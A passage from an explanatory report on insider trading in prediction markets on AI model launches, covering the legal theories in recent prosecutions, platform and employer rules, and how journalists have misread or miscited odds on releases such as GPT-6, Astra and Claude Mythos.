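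Inside information can also go out of date. *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, recounts the allegation that Spagnuolo first bet on Kendrick Lamar to be the most-searched person and switched to d4vd when Google's internal data changed.

### Is it illegal?

In classical insider trading, a company's employee takes advantage of its shareholders, to whom the employee owes a duty. The law firm Akin writes in *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* that prediction market cases are unlikely to fit that theory. A Google engineer has no such duty to a stranger who sells him a Polymarket share. Prosecutors instead rely on misappropriation, arguing that Spagnuolo took Google's information and used it in breach of his duty to keep it confidential.

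The commodities charge also depends on whether the contracts are swaps, a type of financial derivative that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reported that Spagnuolo's lawyers were considering several defences. In September 2026 they asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the trading was gambling. If the court agrees that the contracts aren't swaps, the commodities charge will probably fail. The wire fraud charge could survive, because it doesn't depend on what kind of contract he bought.

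In other New York cases, a judge and prosecutors have taken different positions on whether event contracts are swaps. In November a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on another platform, Novig, were not swaps, and refused to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws, according to *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (Tupikova, 2026). Prosecutors have charged a US soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. They maintain that contracts on the capture are swaps because the contracts "are inherently economic", as *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports. That question has been left for Van Dyke's trial, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026).

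Sidley's lawyers think it is harder to argue that contracts on search rankings are swaps, because the rankings mainly affect Google's own revenue, while Maduro's removal could affect world oil prices. Contracts on model launches look closer to the Maduro contracts. Launches can plausibly move the shares of rivals and suppliers, and if Andrews and Farboodi are right, they also move Treasury yields.

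To prove wire fraud, prosecutors have to show that the information was property. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on advance knowledge of what its homepage would feature. The court held that confidential information counts as property only if it has economic value of its own to the business. Prosecutors therefore stress that Google gains attention and advertising revenue by keeping the search results secret until a coordinated release. A laboratory could make a similar argument about a model launch. But Google told Fortune that Spagnuolo had used "a tool available to all employees", so his lawyers could argue that the company wasn't guarding the data very closely.

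The court may also have to decide how far US law reaches. Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen living in Switzerland and allegedly traded on Polymarket's international platform, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*.

### Do insiders help?

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has defended informed trading. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, he told Axios that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". He also told *60 Minutes* that it was good for people to have an edge. If a market's purpose is to inform the public, an insider is its most useful trader. Juraj Bednar, an X user, made this point in the argument over AlphaRaccoon: "People bet to learn when it's released. Someone just told them."

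Other traders help to spread the information. On the messaging site Discord, users look for large, unusual trades and encourage each other to copy them, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). An insider's trade of a few thousand dollars can then move the price much further than it would alone. A confident but uninformed trader can have the same effect, because the people copying a wallet can't see who owns it.

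The public benefit also seems small for most model launches. Few people would act differently on Wednesday if they learned that a model was coming on Thursday. In the example above, other traders paid $18,000 for the public to get that news.

Losses like these can also make later forecasts worse. Suppose a trader thinks a launch has a 30% chance and offers both to buy and to sell Yes shares. Of every hundred people who respond, ten know whether the launch is coming, and the other ninety buy or sell at random. If it is coming, 55 of the hundred will buy; if it isn't, 45 will. A purchase should therefore raise the trader's estimate from 30% to about 34%, and a sale should lower it to about 26%. To break even, the trader has to sell shares at about 34 cents and buy them at about 26. With more insiders the gap widens, and ordinary traders have less reason to take part. Once they leave, insiders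 have nobody to profit from, and the price no longer reflects what they know.

Employers also object to insider trading because rival labs can learn a launch date from the price, and because an engineer who holds No shares has a reason to delay the launch. Coplan is right that insiders usually make the price more accurate when they buy, but a market open to insiders may well have less accurate prices in the long run.

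### The rules now

OpenAI's policies prohibit employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets", spokesperson Kayla Wood told Wired. Google called betting on confidential information a serious breach of its policies and put Spagnuolo on leave. More companies are making sure their rules against trading shares on confidential information also cover prediction markets, according to The Information. Debevoise's lawyers advise companies to define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches.

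As the companies describe them, these rules forbid employees to use confidential information but not to bet on their employer, so an employee could claim to have relied on a leak in the press. In the search case, investigators could compare the times when Spagnuolo allegedly opened Google's data with the times of his trades, but an employee can learn a launch date from a colleague in conversation, which no access log would record.

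Polymarket told Axios that it was committed to enforcing its rules and called itself the only prediction platform whose cooperation had led to insider trading charges in the United States (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026). Kalshi says it bans insider trading, and in February 2026 it banned two people it accused of the practice, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. Sidley reports that around the time of the Spagnuolo charges, a leading platform it doesn't name said it would make some users verify their employer before they trade in higher-risk markets. That could keep an OpenAI engineer out of a market on the next GPT, but the engineer could still pass information to a friend.

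## How have journalists and AI commentators used the odds?

Most people who see Polymarket's prices see them in a news article or newsletter, where a writer has already interpreted them. Some writers report the odds as news. Others use them to support a rumour, suggest that something has leaked, or measure how a delay changed expectations.

### The price as the news

On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), an article for investors based on the post, called the figure "far too high" for anyone invested in AI infrastructure to ignore, because people with real money at risk had set it.

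The article didn't say how much money was involved or what would count as a pause. If halting one Anthropic training run for a few days counted, a 40% chance would mean little for chipmakers, but it would be startling if Anthropic had to stop all training. The article's only source was Polymarket's own post, which also advertised the market.

Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, ran a headline in July 2026 saying that GPT-6 "Will Arrive by September". The price behind it was 77%, so traders still saw almost a one in four chance that it wouldn't. The deadline in the headline was also ambiguous. The contract ran until 30 September, but "by September" can easily mean before the month begins, and traders gave that only about a 35% chance. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, so the headline was right only if "by September" included September itself.

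### Support for a rumour

The investment note *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* cited the 75% price in August 2025 as a reason to expect GPT-5 within days. It also cited Sam Altman's comments and press leaks, but according to the note these had moved the odds, so they weren't separate evidence. The price should have made a reader who had already seen the leaks only slightly more confident.

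The price adds information if traders judge leaks better than most readers do, or if some traders know more than the press. The note mentioned speculation that insiders had made the large purchases from new accounts, but it gave no evidence.

Reports of the odds are more useful when the writer says what moved the price. In April 2026, Miller linked the 93% price for GPT-5.5 to a leak from Codex, which a reader could look up. In June, *Market Insights on Anthropic's Mythos AI Release Plans* (Miller, 2026) reported that the price of Claude Mythos being released by 15 June had jumped from 29% to 75.8% "following speculation about an impending launch". That speculation could have come from a reporter with good sources or from traders repeating each other's guesses.

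The speculation was right. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a sister model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, the day of Miller's article, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). *Markets Bet 60% Chance Anthropic Mythos Drops Today* (2026), an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, is dated 10 June, but "today" meant 9 June. A reader who relied on the page's date would have thought the model was not yet out.

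### Measuring the reaction to a delay

A price can fall sharply because a model is late or because it has already come out. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Delays AI Model Release Due to Security Risks* confused the two on 17 April 2026. The contract on a release of Claude 4.7 that day had fallen from 32% to 0.1% because the model was already out, but the article presented the fall as a reaction to Anthropic holding back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

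The same site had published the real explanation a day earlier. *Anthropic Confirms Claude Opus 4.7 Release, Boosts Prediction Market Confidence* (Miller, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The contract for that day rose from 46% to 100%, and those for 17 and 19 April fell to zero because only one date could pay out. The article about the delay also quoted a price of 99.9% for a contract with a 31 May date. That price would be inconsistent with traders expecting a long delay, but it is normal for a "released by" contract once the model is out.

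Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, used the odds more carefully, by comparing prices for the same contract before and after an event. Its *Mantic Monday* looked at how traders reacted when Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a national security risk. The chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. The blog concluded that the markets had "shrugged off" the designation. That fairly describes the price of Yes, but the chance that Anthropic would fall short had risen from 10% to 17%, a substantial change.

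Decrypt's August 2026 article on GPT-6 made no such comparison. Published after OpenAI said it had slowed the release, the article presented traders as still confident, with a release priced at 59% by 15 September and 72% by 30 September. Those prices reflect traders' confidence after the announcement, but not how much the announcement had changed it. The July prices are not a direct baseline because they came from a different contract.

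### One model, two contracts

On 1 August, OpenAI disclosed that its next major model was called Astra. Polymarket then opened a market on Astra, *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), while the older market on GPT-6 continued. OpenAI could have released Astra without calling it GPT-6, so the Astra contracts could have paid out even if the GPT-6 contracts did not.

Kalshi had the same pair of contracts. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that on 2 September, the day before the launch, a contract on Astra coming out before October cost 98 to 99 cents, while one on "a model called GPT-6 or greater" cost 87 to 89 cents. Traders were almost sure that the model was coming, but they saw roughly a one in ten chance that OpenAI would call it something else.

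Decrypt's 59% probably came from Polymarket's Astra market, which had about $27,600 in trading volume at the time. In mid-August, the Astra contract for 15 September had $13,473 in volume and a price of 40%, while the barely traded GPT-6 contract with the same deadline was at 21%. The apparent jump from 21% to 59% in four days therefore seems to mix two contracts. GPT-6's apparent recovery from 43% to 72% after OpenAI's announcement seems to do the same. In the Astra market, the price for 30 September had fallen from 78% to 72%.

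The volume figure can also mislead. The Astra page showed $161,418 at the top, the total for five deadlines. The 15 August contract, which was about to expire at a price of 1%, accounted for $63,225 of that. Anyone who quoted the total beside the 15 September price would have overstated the amount traded on the September contract twelvefold.

Comparisons between platforms can also mislead. On 9 June, Polymarket's price for a Mythos release by 30 June was 88%, according to Miller, while MEXC gave Kalshi's price for a release before 1 July as 43%. If both contracts had the same rules and both prices were current, a trader could have locked in a profit by buying Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket. The gap more likely came from different rules or from prices taken at different times.

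Stokastic's *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) describes two later Kalshi markets in which the wording of the rules mattered. One contract was on the next "Mythos-class" model. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sold to anyone with a Pro subscription, satisfied it because it belonged to the same tier as Mythos. The other contract was on a public release of Mythos. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations in an invite-only beta, so that contract stayed open and holders of Yes shares would have received nothing, even though a headline saying that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 would have been true.

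### From Decrypt to Taiwan

Decrypt's August article also compared Polymarket's 72% for a release by 30 September with a figure of 31% from Myriad. This doesn't show that Myriad's traders were far more doubtful, because the 31% can't have been their estimate for a release by 30 September. They also put 39% on a release in the week from 31 August to 6 September, which falls before that deadline.

The 31% presumably covers a separate part of September. If so, Myriad's traders gave about a 70% chance of a release between 31 August and 30 September, almost the same as Polymarket's 72%.

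Yahoo Finance republished the article, and on 19 August the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 summarised Yahoo's version. The summary says that "most traders" on Myriad saw 30 September as the most likely deadline, at 31%, but then gives 39% for the earlier week. A 31% price doesn't mean that most traders expect that outcome, and 30 September can't be the most likely deadline if the earlier week is at 39%.

The summary also leaves out Decrypt's name and the volume of each contract. The only volume it gives is $2 billion a week for all prediction markets, which makes a price based on $27,600 in trading look much more significant than it was. It wrongly says that the size of the bets, rather than the price, reflects the chance of the event. It also reports that the chance of a release by 30 September had slipped from about 78% in July, but this compares two different contracts, one on GPT-6 and one on Astra.

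Another version of Decrypt's article, WorldPing's *Markets Confident OpenAI Releases Its Next AI Model in Weeks*, cuts the story to one sentence saying that traders were betting on a release within weeks. It leaves out the odds, so readers can't tell what probability "confident" refers to. It credits the original reporting to Decrypt but sends readers to Hacker News, a discussion site, for the full report.

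### What commentators have inferred

Rocket Drew, a reporter at The Information, suggested in December 2025 that bets on AI may offer clues about what people who follow the field expect, including when AGI will arrive. Drew cited the 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026. He also cited Manifold, where traders gave even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036.

These figures are for different questions, and they would be hard to reconcile as forecasts of the same event. A 50% chance by 2036 is about 7% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and less than that in 2026 if the chance rises over time. The price for an announcement in 2026 was about twice as high. Traders may have thought that OpenAI would declare AGI before most people agreed that it existed. The difference between platforms could also explain the gap, since Manifold's traders risk only play money.

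Jack Kubinec was more sceptical in *Prediction markets*, a December 2025 issue of the newsletter The Deep View. He reported a 49% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-6 by the end of June 2026, which he took as a sign that traders didn't expect OpenAI to move very quickly. But he warned readers not to rely too much on such prices, because Polymarket and Kalshi advertise heavily to ordinary people who are unlikely to have special knowledge of OpenAI's plans.

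His best evidence came from markets on takeovers. Traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance and OpenAI a 29% chance of being acquired by the end of 2026, although hardly anyone could have afforded either company. A No share on Anthropic cost 64 cents and would return 56% in about a year if nobody bought the company. Traders' reluctance to lock up their money can't explain a return that large, so the price does look irrational, unless there was too little trading for it to mean anything.

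This criticism applies less to release dates, because a trader can check a forecast within weeks and some people do know the answer. Kubinec doubted that an OpenAI employee would risk a job for a few thousand dollars, but news of the firing at OpenAI came two months later.

Kubinec still thought the odds were useful for gauging public sentiment. This seems too generous, because traders aren't representative of the public and a few large bets can outweigh everyone else's. Whether a 49% chance was pessimistic also depends on how soon one expected GPT-6. OpenAI released it about two months after the June deadline.

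### Who benefits from quoting a price

Decrypt's parent company, Dastan, also owns Myriad. Decrypt disclosed this in its August article, but 商傳媒 omitted the disclosure, so its readers weren't told that the original publisher had an interest in one of the two markets. Quoting Myriad beside Polymarket publicizes the smaller platform and makes the two look equally authoritative. Myriad's figures may still have been accurate, and its 39% for the launch week was a good forecast. But the conflict of interest gave Decrypt a reason to include them whether or not they added new information.

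Larger news organisations also have ties to the industry. CNN, CNBC and Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, have agreements with Polymarket or Kalshi to use prediction-market data in their coverage. These agreements give the platforms an audience and the newsrooms a supply of numbers that change every day. They may also make editors less inclined to ask whether a contract has enough trading to be worth quoting, though they don't make the prices wrong.

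### What a careful citation contains

A reader needs the exact question, the deadline, the time of the price, the contract's volume and the platform's name. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) gives most of these details. It names Kalshi and distinguishes a contract on Anthropic announcing a stock-market listing by 1 November, which stood near zero, from one for the end of 2026, which stood at 75% on 19 October. It also notes that the prices reflect traders' expectations, not a statement from Anthropic. The article appeared on 27 October, so without the date readers would have assumed that the eight-day-old price was current.

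A writer's choice of deadline can change the story. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 to comply with US export controls. On 24 June, traders put a 93% chance on US customers getting it back by the end of August, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by August 31?*. On 30 June, they put the chance of a return by 3 July at about 24%, judging by the next day's rise in Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*. Without mentioning the deadlines, a writer could have used the first price to say that the model was almost certainly coming back, or the second to say that it probably wasn't. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

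Decrypt could have reported the 59% figure adequately in one sentence: "Around 18 August 2026, Polymarket traders put a 59% chance on OpenAI releasing Astra to the general public by 15 September, in a contract with about $27,600 of trading."
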